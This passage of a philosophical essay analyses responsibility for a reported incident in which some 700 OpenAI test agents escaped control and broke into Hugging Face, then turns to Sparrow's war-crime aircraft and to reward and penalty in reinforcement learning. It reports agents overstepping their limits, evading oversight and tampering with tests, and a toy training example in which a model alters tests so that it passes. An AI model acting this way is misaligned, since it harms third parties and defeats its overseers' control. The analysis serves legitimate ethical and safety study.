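| The shared AI model | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the 700 agents | 699 | 1/700 |

If one agent had refused, the other 699 would have gone ahead. The attack would have depended on a single agent only if all the others had dropped out. Either cancelling the test or using an AI model that didn't behave this way would have prevented the attack without any other change.

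METR found that, in the real attack, a few agents made the discoveries that let the others in, and some agents coordinated the rest. An agent would score 1, like the voters in the 6–5 election, if it made a discovery that the attack needed and that nobody else would have made. Nobody knows whether another agent would have made the same discovery soon afterwards. The attack may also have needed many agents at once. If it needed at least m of the 700, each agent would score 1/(701 − m), which is 1/601 if it needed 100 agents and 1 if it needed all 700.

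The attackers also ran on more than one AI model. METR estimates that an unreleased research model powered about 95% of the 700 attackers and that GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5%, or around 35. Suppose again that any one agent would have been enough. Then removing either model alone would not have prevented the attack, and each model scores 1/2, like the matches.

Adding a variable for the second AI model also changes the agents' scores. To make the attack depend on one of the 35 Sol agents, we remove the research model (one change) and the other 34 Sol agents (34 changes), so k is 35 and the agent's score is 1/36. For an agent running on the research model, k is 1 + 664, or 665, and the score is 1/666. The Sol agents now look more than eighteen times as responsible as the others, although they did nothing different.

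This is a problem for anyone who hopes to calculate responsibility from a formula. Chockler and Halpern define their scores relative to a causal model, so people have to defend the variables they choose, much as Floridi's observers have to defend their level of abstraction. The simple version seems better here, because the research model drove the attack and the Sol agents probably wouldn't have managed it alone.

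A causal model can also include things that people failed to do. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The lack of monitoring is a cause with a score of 1 only if staff would have acted on that alert, and on 27 June they had an alert and let the run continue.

The numbers are still useful for deciding what to change. Persuading a hundred agents to refuse would not have stopped the attack if the remaining 600 were enough to carry it out, but a better decision about the test could have prevented it. The numbers are less useful for deciding who was at fault. A high score does not prove fault, since security flaws at Hugging Face may also score 1 if the agents could not have got in without them, just as the cyclist would not have been hit if she had stayed at home. A low score does not excuse anyone either.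 If 700 people join a lynching that any one of them could have carried out, each is a murderer despite scoring only 1/700.

### What people believed beforehand

Causal scores don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore added a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degree of responsibility across all the situations she thought possible before she acted, weighted by how likely she thought each one was.

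They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But before firing, each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The same calculation works for the decision to restart OpenAI's tests on 7 July. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a manager thought there was a 2% chance that the agents would break into another company. In the simple model, her decision scores 1 if they do and 0 if they don't:

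(0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0) = 0.02

Another manager might have connected the message board in May, the alarm in June and the takeover of the internal service, and estimated the chance at 30%. His degree of blame for the same decision would be 0.30.

The measure seems to favour people who don't ask questions. As a remedy, Chockler and Halpern discuss using the beliefs that someone ought to have had. A doctor who kills a patient with a drug may not have known it was dangerous, but a court will ask whether a competent doctor would have known.

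Much of the dispute between California and OpenAI is about this. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. OpenAI replies in its report that the agents used previously unknown software flaws, and that the people who responded in July did not grasp what another team had seen in May. But it concedes, with hindsight, that it should have responded faster to some early signals. The defence about the two teams is weak, because a company can arrange for its teams to tell each other about escaped agents.

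For the same reason, the attack is not a clear example of Matthias's responsibility gap. Investigators quickly found warnings that people had missed or misjudged, although no one had predicted exactly what the agents would do.

One could calculate a degree of blame for the agents as well. If an agent gave equal odds to being the only one that could finish the attack and to being one of 700 that could, its degree of blame would be about 0.501. But the formula uses only probabilities, so a rescuer with the same odds of being the only one or one of 700 would get the same number. The number doesn't depend on whether the agent understands what harm is, or whether blame could mean anything to it, so we can't use it to decide whether the agent is morally responsible.

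### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI began by stopping the tests. By 23 July, it had shut down all work that used the family of research models behind the attack, apart from one version that it found and shut down on 29 July. It restricted access to the models and moved them into secure storage. Floridi's scheme of censure would class this as quarantine, because OpenAI kept the models instead of deleting them. OpenAI quarantined the models rather than individual agents because staff could have started another 700 agents from the same model.

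Confining a model does not remove whatever made it behave badly. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and tampering had become more common as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It is now changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other exercises are meant to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

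OpenAI also rebuilt the test environments with stricter isolation and less internet access. It has some evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. In a test it designed after the attack, its models were over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

OpenAI's changes to its own procedures address the human side of the failure. The company now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. New rules set out which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. If the alarm counted as serious, the on-call staff on 27 June would have needed to show that it was false before letting the run continue under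 these rules. OpenAI also paused some training over the summer, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

There is less on record about repairing the damage. OpenAI notified the affected organisations and worked with the maker of the flawed software to fix it. Its published plan covers security, monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and incident response. The plan does not list compensation for Hugging Face, which had to investigate the attack and clean up after it.

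The changes were expensive, and OpenAI says they delayed its research. The expense and delay were side effects of the repairs, not a penalty that anyone imposed, and OpenAI might have accepted them even if no authority had taken an interest.

### What the states demanded

In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct". They told the company to preserve its records and to protect any employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop all tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them safely. Although they condemned OpenAI, the only restriction they asked for would prevent further harm. They described the attack as an attempt to steal an answer key, which was the common view before METR's report pointed to the scorer instead.

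California went further. Bonta's office announced an investigation in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September, and on 16 November sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Bonta alleges that they broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that their model testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights shared by a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. California still has to prove its allegations in court.

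The suit asks for court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, which amounts to forced repair. It also asks for restitution, which would return any money or property that OpenAI had obtained improperly. This may not help Hugging Face much, because OpenAI did not receive what Hugging Face lost. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the violations. That fits the theory that wrongdoers deserve to lose an unfair advantage, since a laboratory that skips safeguards can get ahead of more careful rivals.

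The clearest sanction is a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. How much this would hurt depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, once against each of the two defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted a million misled users, the same calculation would give $5 billion.

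Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who wrote in reply that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents, and said that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. But Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

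Pusateri's point about other laboratories may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. As a defence it could backfire, because if every laboratory has identified the danger, OpenAI should have foreseen it. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, four campaigning organisations ask a Californian court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. They cite the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including some that involved Anthropic's models.

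### Who was blamed

The authorities blamed OpenAI and did not ask any court to punish the agents or the AI model. They could sue the company without deciding whether a machine can be responsible. In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and treats the agents' behaviour as a predictable result of OpenAI's choices. OpenAI attributes more to the agents, writing of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Both descriptions can be true, since a company may be at fault for an attack it never ordered.

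Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, was gentler, saying in July that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. On Strawson's view, a lack of malice would be a good reason not to resent OpenAI as one would resent a burglar. OpenAI could still be blamed for carelessness, which can also show too little regard for other people.

OpenAI's report gives only the roles of the on-call staff and the leaders who misjudged the warnings, so outsiders cannot tell whether these people were careless or had been given an impossible job. The Iowa letter cites press reports that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from the company's tests. If so, blaming whoever was on call on 27 June would be unfair, and the fault would lie more with those who decided how many tests to run and how many people to watch them.

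By late November, OpenAI had repaired its models and procedures, and public officials had blamed it, but no court had yet granted the sanctions sought against it. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes Bonta's newsletter of 22 November, in which he wrote that he had sued the company "to hold it accountable". If he wins, the penalties may give OpenAI and its rivals a reason to be more careful, but they will affect the agents only through the changes those companies decide to make.

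## The autonomous weapon that commits a war crime

California could sue OpenAI partly because people at the company had seen warnings and let the tests continue. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined a case in which a machine does something terrible even though nobody need have been careless.

An aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It bombs them deliberately, having neither mistaken its target nor misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or meant to frighten the soldiers looking on, or was avenging other robots that the enemy had destroyed. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

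Sparrow's aircraft acts on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and it can revise them through experience. This sets it apart from missiles that find their own way to a target, which Sparrow considers ethically no different from other long-range weapons. An observer would describe what the aircraft did as revenge even if it had only weighed goals such as protecting its own side's forces and damaging the enemy's morale, and the word "revenge" appeared nowhere in its software. Zac Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, suggests a more ordinary motive: the aircraft knows that other enemy troops recently faked a surrender and then attacked.

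### Nobody to put on trial

Sparrow concludes that armies may not use such a weapon. His argument has four premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they could neither control nor predict what the aircraft would do.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because the officer's orders did not determine the aircraft's choice.
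4. The aircraft cannot, because nobody can punish it.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, he says, and the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying the criminals. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

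The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, the aircraft learns, which raises the same problem as Matthias's learning machines. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after the children leave home.

An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same is true of weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the more an aircraft really chooses its own targets, which a shell can't do, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer.

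Armies could avoid the problem for a while by requiring a human to approve every attack. Sparrow expects them to drop that requirement because air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can disrupt the radio links. Even with the requirement, approval may give a pilot little real control if the pilot has to rely on a computer display that marks other aircraft as friend or foe.

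### Why the aircraft cannot be responsible

Sparrow's argument about the aircraft itself starts from the claim that anything fitting to blame or praise must also be fitting to punish or reward. We may be unable to punish a criminal who has died or fled, but it must at least make sense to punish him. If we cannot imagine punishing a machine, it cannot be responsible.

The army could lock the aircraft in a hangar, restrict it through its programming, send electric shocks through its damage sensors, or destroy it. If the aircraft earned wages, the army could also dock them. Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the aircraft suffers, and suffers in a way that moves us. Needing oil or losing the ability to play chess online would not satisfy relatives who asked whether the machine had suffered enough.

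His test is to suppose that we punish the aircraft and then learn that another one nearby dropped the bomb. If we had really punished the first aircraft, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

A machine that passed this test would be a full "moral person", in Sparrow's words. It could be responsible for the bombing, but we would also have to care about its death as we care about a soldier's. Armies want robots to avoid risking soldiers' lives, but sending this one into battle would risk a life that mattered just as much. Sparrow believes no machine will ever pass the test.

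There are other reasons to build such weapons besides sparing soldiers, however. Zając's *Punishing Robots* mentions greater precision and a capacity for self-sacrifice that could reduce civilian deaths. These reasons could still hold if the machine turned out to be a person, but ordering it to sacrifice itself would then need the same justification as ordering a soldier to.

The step from responsibility to punishment is more doubtful. *Corporate Criminals and Punishment Theory* (2016) argues that companies are agents capable of moral judgement, but that nobody can punish them because they cannot suffer. On this view, a court can sentence a company and harm it, but the sentence is not a punishment. If this view is coherent, an agent can be responsible without being punishable.

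### The child soldier's commander

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the commander who sends him out does not control what he does. But the child doesn't fully understand why killing is wrong, or how a punishment would relate to what he did, so punishing him would be inappropriate. If he kills civilians, Sparrow thinks nobody is responsible. The problem is not that children are unreliable, since a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Child soldiers are more than tools but less than responsible adults, and Sparrow expects robot weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

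The comparison is inexact, because a child soldier can suffer and is excused for his lack of understanding, whereas Sparrow excludes the aircraft because it cannot suffer, however much it understands. Someone who thinks blame depends on understanding could accept everything Sparrow says about children and still blame a machine that understood what it had done.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reject his verdict on the commanders. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is only nearly competent to do it, as when someone lets a learner driver drive off alone. They contrast this with the 1993 murder of the British toddler James Bulger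 by two ten-year-old boys, whom nobody had armed and sent out. Assuming that the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's officer had enough control to be blameworthy, because he could choose whether to activate the weapon. That choice gave him control over the launch, but the crime was the decision to bomb the column. Whether he is to blame for the bombing depends on what he had reason to expect. Kony could expect his child soldiers to kill civilians. An officer whose aircraft had respected every earlier surrender is more like the commander of a good soldier who one day murders a prisoner. We wouldn't normally blame that commander, but we would blame the soldier.

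Operators with little influence over what a weapon does have an even better excuse. *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls them "cooked apples", people who are not responsible because their role in the system has become too small.

### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller also deny that every wrongful death in war needs a culprit. They start with cases in which a bridge collapses and kills people. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroyed a well-built bridge, and making it any stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is at fault for the deaths.

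They call the reliability a system ought to have its "tolerance level". For example, a robot weapon might be allowed to attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. Regulators would be to blame if they failed to set and enforce a proper level, engineers if they failed to meet it, and officers if they used the robot in conditions it was not built for. If all of them did their jobs, some civilians would still die, and nobody would be to blame.

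Simpson and Müller say this is acceptable only if the robots pose less risk to the other side's non-combatants than an all-human army would, and only if that risk is as low as technology allows. They explain why with imaginary policies, two of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman. In their example, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose how to reduce it.

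| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but does so by making a million people five times as likely to die as before. Robot weapons would be like F if they moved the dangers of war from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller argue that if their conditions hold, robots are more like policy G, because the soldiers they replace face no risk and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from human troops. Policy H would be fairer, but robots cannot provide it.

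The argument then depends on whether robots would be safer for civilians. Simpson and Müller call this a deep and difficult question, and the two roboticists they cite, Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, disagree about it.

Cogley objects that the argument suits only simple machines, such as ones that attack armoured vehicles and ignore cars. Suppose that an army trains a battalion so well that civilians are safer than ever, and that one of its soldiers then commits a war crime. We could still ask whether he deserved blame, even though the overall risk was low. The bombing of the column is more like this crime than like the collapse of a bridge, because the aircraft knew that the soldiers were surrendering. For a machine that advanced, Simpson and Müller would have to rely on their other reply, that the people who sent it are responsible.

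Their argument still seriously weakens Sparrow's first premise. He already tolerates accidents for which nobody is to blame. If one weapon would kill a hundred civilians with someone to prosecute for each death, and another would kill ten with nobody to prosecute, the civilians would have good reason to prefer the second.

Sparrow could answer that the second weapon shows less respect for those it kills. But according to his later article *Robots and Respect*, the strongest form of that argument depends on thinking of the robot as the killer. If a robot is only the means by which an officer kills, the officer can be blamed, and what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. Simpson and Müller expect the convention to change as robots become familiar, as it did with artillery. A 2016 reply to Sparrow in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect*, denies that autonomous weapons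 differ from accepted ones in this way.

### Signing for the deaths in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible and that it cannot be the machine. They propose that a president or a general volunteer to sign a "blank check" before the army uses its robots. The signer would publicly accept blame and punishment for whatever the robots did, as well as praise for anything they did well. The signer would have to understand the risk and agree freely. If nobody was willing to sign, the army should not use the robots. Champagne and Tonkens compare the signer to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct as part of her job, even if she did nothing to cause it.

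This would give a powerful person a strong reason to have the robots tested properly. It seems workable as a way of assigning liability, but it is harder to see how a signature could make anyone morally blameworthy. A woman who volunteers to serve her brother's prison sentence does not become guilty of his burglary. A general who signs without proper tests deserves blame for carelessness, but she would deserve it even if she hadn't signed. If she signs after every reasonable test and the aircraft bombs the column anyway, punishing her means punishing an innocent person who agreed to it.

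Sparrow's wording leaves some room for the proposal, because he says that respect for the enemy requires someone to "accept responsibility" or to be capable of bearing it. The general does accept it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) offer a possible reason why she should, arguing that people who use autonomous machines lend the machines their own right to act. She could also tell the relatives why she sent the aircraft, but she could not justify its reasons for bombing men who were surrendering, because they were not her reasons.

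### Penalties and machine guilt

Zając agrees with Sparrow about the programmers and the officers but thinks he is too quick to rule out the machine. An army can incapacitate a robot by switching it off and rehabilitate it by retraining it, whether or not it has feelings. Deterrence works on humans through unpleasant experiences such as pain, shame and loneliness, but Zając argues that it could work on anything that avoids having its goals frustrated.

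In one of his examples, a commander orders a robot to clear a house of armed enemies. If any unarmed person dies, the commander adds, there is a 90% probability that the mission will count as a failure. Suppose that the robot could certainly clear the house by throwing grenades into every room, killing civilians as well, but has only a 30% chance of clearing it without killing anyone unarmed. With grenades, its chance of success is:

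1.00 × (1 − 0.90) = 10%

This is less than 30%, so the robot does not use the grenades. It would use them only if its chance of success without them fell below 10%.

The penalty does influence the robot, but once one unarmed person has died, the probability of failure stays at 90% however many more the robot kills. Zając notices a similar problem with an order that permits up to three such deaths. A robot that had cleared three rooms of a house without harming a civilian could throw grenades into the fourth if only three civilians were inside. He concludes that humans should keep revising the orders as events unfold. Some systems may not respond to penalties at all. In a simulated society of AI agents described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the agent that received nearly all the sanctions kept offending.

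Zając concedes that nobody can take retribution on a machine that feels nothing, but he thinks this matters little compared with the lives that robots might save. Countries often give up retribution for peace, he says, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito of Japan. If robots do save lives, he needs to show only that other things can matter more than retribution, and the example does show that. Champagne and Tonkens raise a different difficulty, which is that reprogramming a robot may prevent the next atrocity but is not a response to the one that has already happened.

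Cogley responds that useful military robots will have to learn from moral criticism, as soldiers do, because nobody can write rules for every situation the robots will meet. He imagines giving them "machine guilt", an internal state that records that an act was wrong and how wrong it was, and that changes how the robot assesses similar acts. The robot would feel no pain. Its moral abilities might extend only to war, just as a program can play Go very well but be unable to play chess. In his version of the case, officers could tell the aircraft that a trick by other soldiers did not excuse bombing these ones, and the aircraft could acknowledge this and change how it treats white flags.

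Cogley thinks such a robot would deserve blame. Blame serves partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to admit it, and it could do both here. He accepts that treatment which cannot harm the robot is not strictly punishment, so he uses "punishment*" to mean destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He thinks this could still deter, educate and restore trust. If some people felt cheated because the robot had not been hurt, he would fault their desire to hurt it.

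Cogley also admits that engineers could build robots that felt machine guilt and corrected themselves as soon as someone told them they had done wrong. Such robots would not need punishment*, which starts to look like an indirect way of correcting them. Destroying a robot that has just corrected itself also loses what it learned, unless someone copies the correction to other robots first.

The philosopher Bill Wringe (2012) asks why we should care whether companies and nations express remorse, and we can ask the same about machine guilt. A soldier's remorse may matter to his victims' families because facing what he did is painful for him. The aircraft's acknowledgement would reassure them about its next mission, but it might not mean anything more to them.

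### Does punishment need suffering?

Sparrow assumes that punishment requires suffering and gives his reasons only in a note. He says there that desert seems to require suffering, that deterrence also suggests it is needed, and that reform may or may not require it.

He is right about desert, at least if what wrongdoers deserve is to suffer. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, which even God could not send to hell or understand as deserving to suffer there. Some philosophers think instead that wrongdoers deserve to lose an unfair advantage, but it is hard to see what advantage the aircraft gained for itself by bombing the column.

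The argument that punishment requires feeling is weaker when the aim is deterrence. Zając's robot avoids a penalty because the penalty would make its mission less likely to succeed, so it doesn't have to dread anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly treats AI agents' goals as a matter of behavior, without claiming that the agents feel fear or satisfaction. Reform requires only that training can change the robot, and incapacitation requires even less.

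Condemnation is harder to classify. A court could condemn the bombing in words, and a robot like Cogley's might understand them. But punishment is supposed to convey condemnation by imposing a burden, and if everyone knows that the robot will not mind being destroyed, destroying it adds little to the condemnation already in the verdict.

Philosophers also disagree about whether suffering is part of the definition of punishment. In *Punishment, Jesters and Judges*, Wringe argues that punishment requires harsh treatment, meaning treatment that a typical individual of the relevant kind would find burdensome. Community service can therefore be a punishment even for a thief who enjoys it. Hanna (2019) disagrees in *The Nature of Punishment Revisited*, arguing that punishment requires an aim to harm.

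The aircraft seems impossible to punish on either view. Wringe's view is easier to satisfy, but a typical robot of this kind finds nothing burdensome. On Hanna's view, an army that knows the aircraft feels nothing cannot be trying to make it suffer. The army could try to frustrate the aircraft's goals, but that would be punishment only if frustrating a goal could harm something without feelings.

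### Scrapping the aircraft

Suppose the army scraps the aircraft after the bombing. Hanna's discussion of confinement helps to show whether this is punishment. A state may imprison a murderer, and it may commit a mentally ill killer who was not culpable to a psychiatric hospital. Both lose their liberty, but normally only the murderer is punished, because the state aims to harm only him.

Scrapping the aircraft to stop it from bombing anyone else is incapacitation, but the army could achieve the same thing by locking it in a hangar or erasing its software. If the army has already done so, scrapping the aircraft only disposes of a machine that nobody wants to repair. The generals could hold a solemn hearing and blow the aircraft up in front of the victims' families. That would resemble an execution and might comfort some of the families, but it would not be a punishment unless it made things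 worse for the aircraft.

Scrapping one aircraft may not be enough if others share its software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that punishing a whole AI model would be disproportionate, because it would also punish "innocent" instances. This objection would be serious if the aircraft could suffer, but as things are, an air force that grounds its whole fleet after one crash does no injustice to the other planes.

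The army also has a reason not to scrap the aircraft too soon. The aircraft's memory may contain the best evidence of why it bombed the column, and so of whether an engineer, an officer or a regulator was at fault. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that because machines cannot suffer punishment, responsibility must remain with the people who develop and use them. This doesn't follow, since those people may be blameless too, as they are in Sparrow's case. But an army cannot know they are blameless until it has investigated.

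Suppose, finally, that investigators discover after the scrapping that another aircraft dropped the bomb. By Sparrow's test, if scrapping the aircraft had been a punishment, the army would now owe it recompense. The army would have lost an expensive machine for no reason, but nobody would owe the aircraft anything, so scrapping it was not a punishment.

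## Reward and penalty in the training of a language model

Instead of scrapping the aircraft, the army could retrain it. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which engineers score a system's behavior with numbers they call rewards and penalties. Courts, parents and employers also hand out rewards and penalties, so people could easily think that AI companies punish their models thousands of times a day.

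### Scoring four attempts

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and writes more text. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks one partly at random, so it can respond to the same request in different ways. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that its makers adjust during training.

Before reinforcement learning, the model has usually learned to write by predicting existing text. It then makes several attempts at a task. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and the training software changes the parameters to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the reward signal. Knoks and Slavkovik call a negative score a penalty in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Menace learned noughts and crosses in much the same way, with beads in place of parameters.

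One standard rule for changing the parameters is the policy gradient with a baseline:

new θ = θ + α × average of [(rᵢ − b) × ∇ log p(yᵢ)]

Here θ stands for the parameters, and α is a small number that sets how far they move. The probability the model gave attempt yᵢ is p(yᵢ), and the grader's score for it is rᵢ. The term ∇ log p(yᵢ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The baseline b is usually the average score of the group. The rule raises the probability of attempts that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of the rest.

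The difference rᵢ − b is the attempt's advantage. Engineers often normalise the advantages, dividing them by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out the scores are.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a faulty program. Two repair the fault, and two cheat by altering the test that the program has to pass. One engineer gives a point for each repair. Another gives nothing for repairs and takes away a point for each attempt that cheats.

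| Attempt | What the model did | First engineer's score | Second engineer's score | Normalised advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaired the program | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | Altered the test | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Altered the test | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Repaired the program | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The first engineer's scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a repair gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1. The second engineer's scores have an average of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, so a repair gets (0 + 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1. The advantages for cheating also match. Withholding the reward therefore changes the parameters in exactly the same way as imposing the penalty.

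A toy model with a single parameter, θ, shows the size of the change. It repairs the program with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% when θ is 0. At that point ∇ log p is +0.5 for a repair and −0.5 for cheating. Multiplying each attempt's gradient by its advantage gives +0.5 for all four attempts, so the average is also +0.5. If α is 0.4, θ rises to 0.2 and the probability of a repair rises to about 55%.

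Normalising also removes the effect of the penalty's severity here. If the second engineer took away 1,000 points for cheating, the advantages would still be +1 and −1. The model can learn from a penalty only if some of its attempts avoid it. If the model cheated in all four attempts and got the same penalty each time, every score would equal the average, so the parameters wouldn't change.

### When the minus sign matters

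Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives a more general version of this result. Imagine an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, T, and receives a reward rₜ at each step. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the total as follows:

Σ(rₜ + c) = Tc + Σrₜ

Adding a constant c to the reward at each of T steps raises the total by Tc whatever the agent does, so the best course of action stays the same. If c is large enough, every penalty becomes a reward and the agent behaves just as before.

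Adding the same amount to every reward can change what an agent learns if its actions affect how long it runs. Suppose it loses a point at every step and can stop after two steps or after ten. Its total is −2 if it stops early and −10 if it carries on, so training favours stopping. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the totals to +2 and +10, so training favours carrying on. An engineer who takes away a point for every minute of work may therefore produce an agent that gives up quickly, and one who adds a point may produce an agent that takes longer than it needs to.

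A constant can also matter if the agent's surroundings react to the number itself. In Tomasik's example, a robot displays its latest reward to a roboticist, who smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones, and the robot's camera picks up the difference. A constant matters too when training uses no baseline. If every score is high, each update makes whatever the model did more likely, whether it was good or bad. These errors cancel out on average, but they make learning slower and less steady, so engineers subtract a baseline.

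### Training compared with punishment and praise

A judge sentences an offender, and a teacher praises the pupil who did the work. Both speak to someone who can answer back. In the training described above, the score goes to the training software, and nobody tells the model what it was. (People can also announce penalties to an agent already in use, but those work through what the agent reads.)

People need to know a rule before they can follow it, and deterrence works only on those who expect a penalty, but training can change a model's behavior without such knowledge or expectation. The toy model would cheat less after the update even if it had no information that altering the test was against the rules. This makes it hard to hold a trained agent answerable. Knoks and Slavkovik mention the worry that such an agent can offer no real justification for a decision beyond the uninformative "it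 maximized the reward". Language models can write more persuasive reasons, but those may not be the actual causes of their decisions.

The engineer may disapprove of cheating, but the score doesn't express that disapproval. Engineers use the same kind of number to discourage long-winded answers, which aren't morally wrong. Praise usually depends on why someone acted. Knoks and Slavkovik contrast a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with one who donates because most doctors have brown eyes. Only the first has responded well to the situation, but a grader that checks only the donation would give both full marks.

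The scores also do not depend on what the model deserves. A lucky guess scores 1, and a careful attempt scores 0 if the grader's test is broken. A student could fairly complain about being marked this way. The model's makers are concerned because the model learns the wrong lesson, as OpenAI's did when training sometimes rewarded cheating. The thousand-point penalty would be a grossly excessive punishment for altering a test, but in the example it has the same effect as a one-point penalty.

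Finally, the attempt in which the model cheated is over before the software changes the parameters. The updated model does not remember the attempt and may go on to run as thousands of agents, none of which altered that test. Someone who leaves prison, by contrast, remembers the crime and may regret it. Prison can change people too, but those who want it to reform offenders hope that the person who committed the crime will come to see it as wrong.

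Training a language model with rewards and penalties is repair, by the definitions used for people. The developers change the model so that it behaves better, and they need not think it deserves the change.

### A penalty only for what the agent caused

Engineers could still try to make the scores follow the rules of fair blame. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) attempts this with a story in which Albert wants to light a campfire in a dry forest. He can use a safe site or an unsafe one that is easier to reach, but a fire at the unsafe site will burn down the forest. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest whatever Albert does.

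Albert gets 10 points for camping safely or 20 for camping unsafely, and loses 100 if the forest burns. Since the forest burns either way, an agent that maximises its points will choose the unsafe site and start the fire itself. Herlau's method therefore multiplies the penalty by a measure of blame.

The method first uses Halpern and Pearl's definition to find the causes of the fire. If Albert camps unsafely, both his campfire and the pyromaniac count as causes, like the two matches thrown into the barn. It then asks how far the agent's action brought each cause forward:

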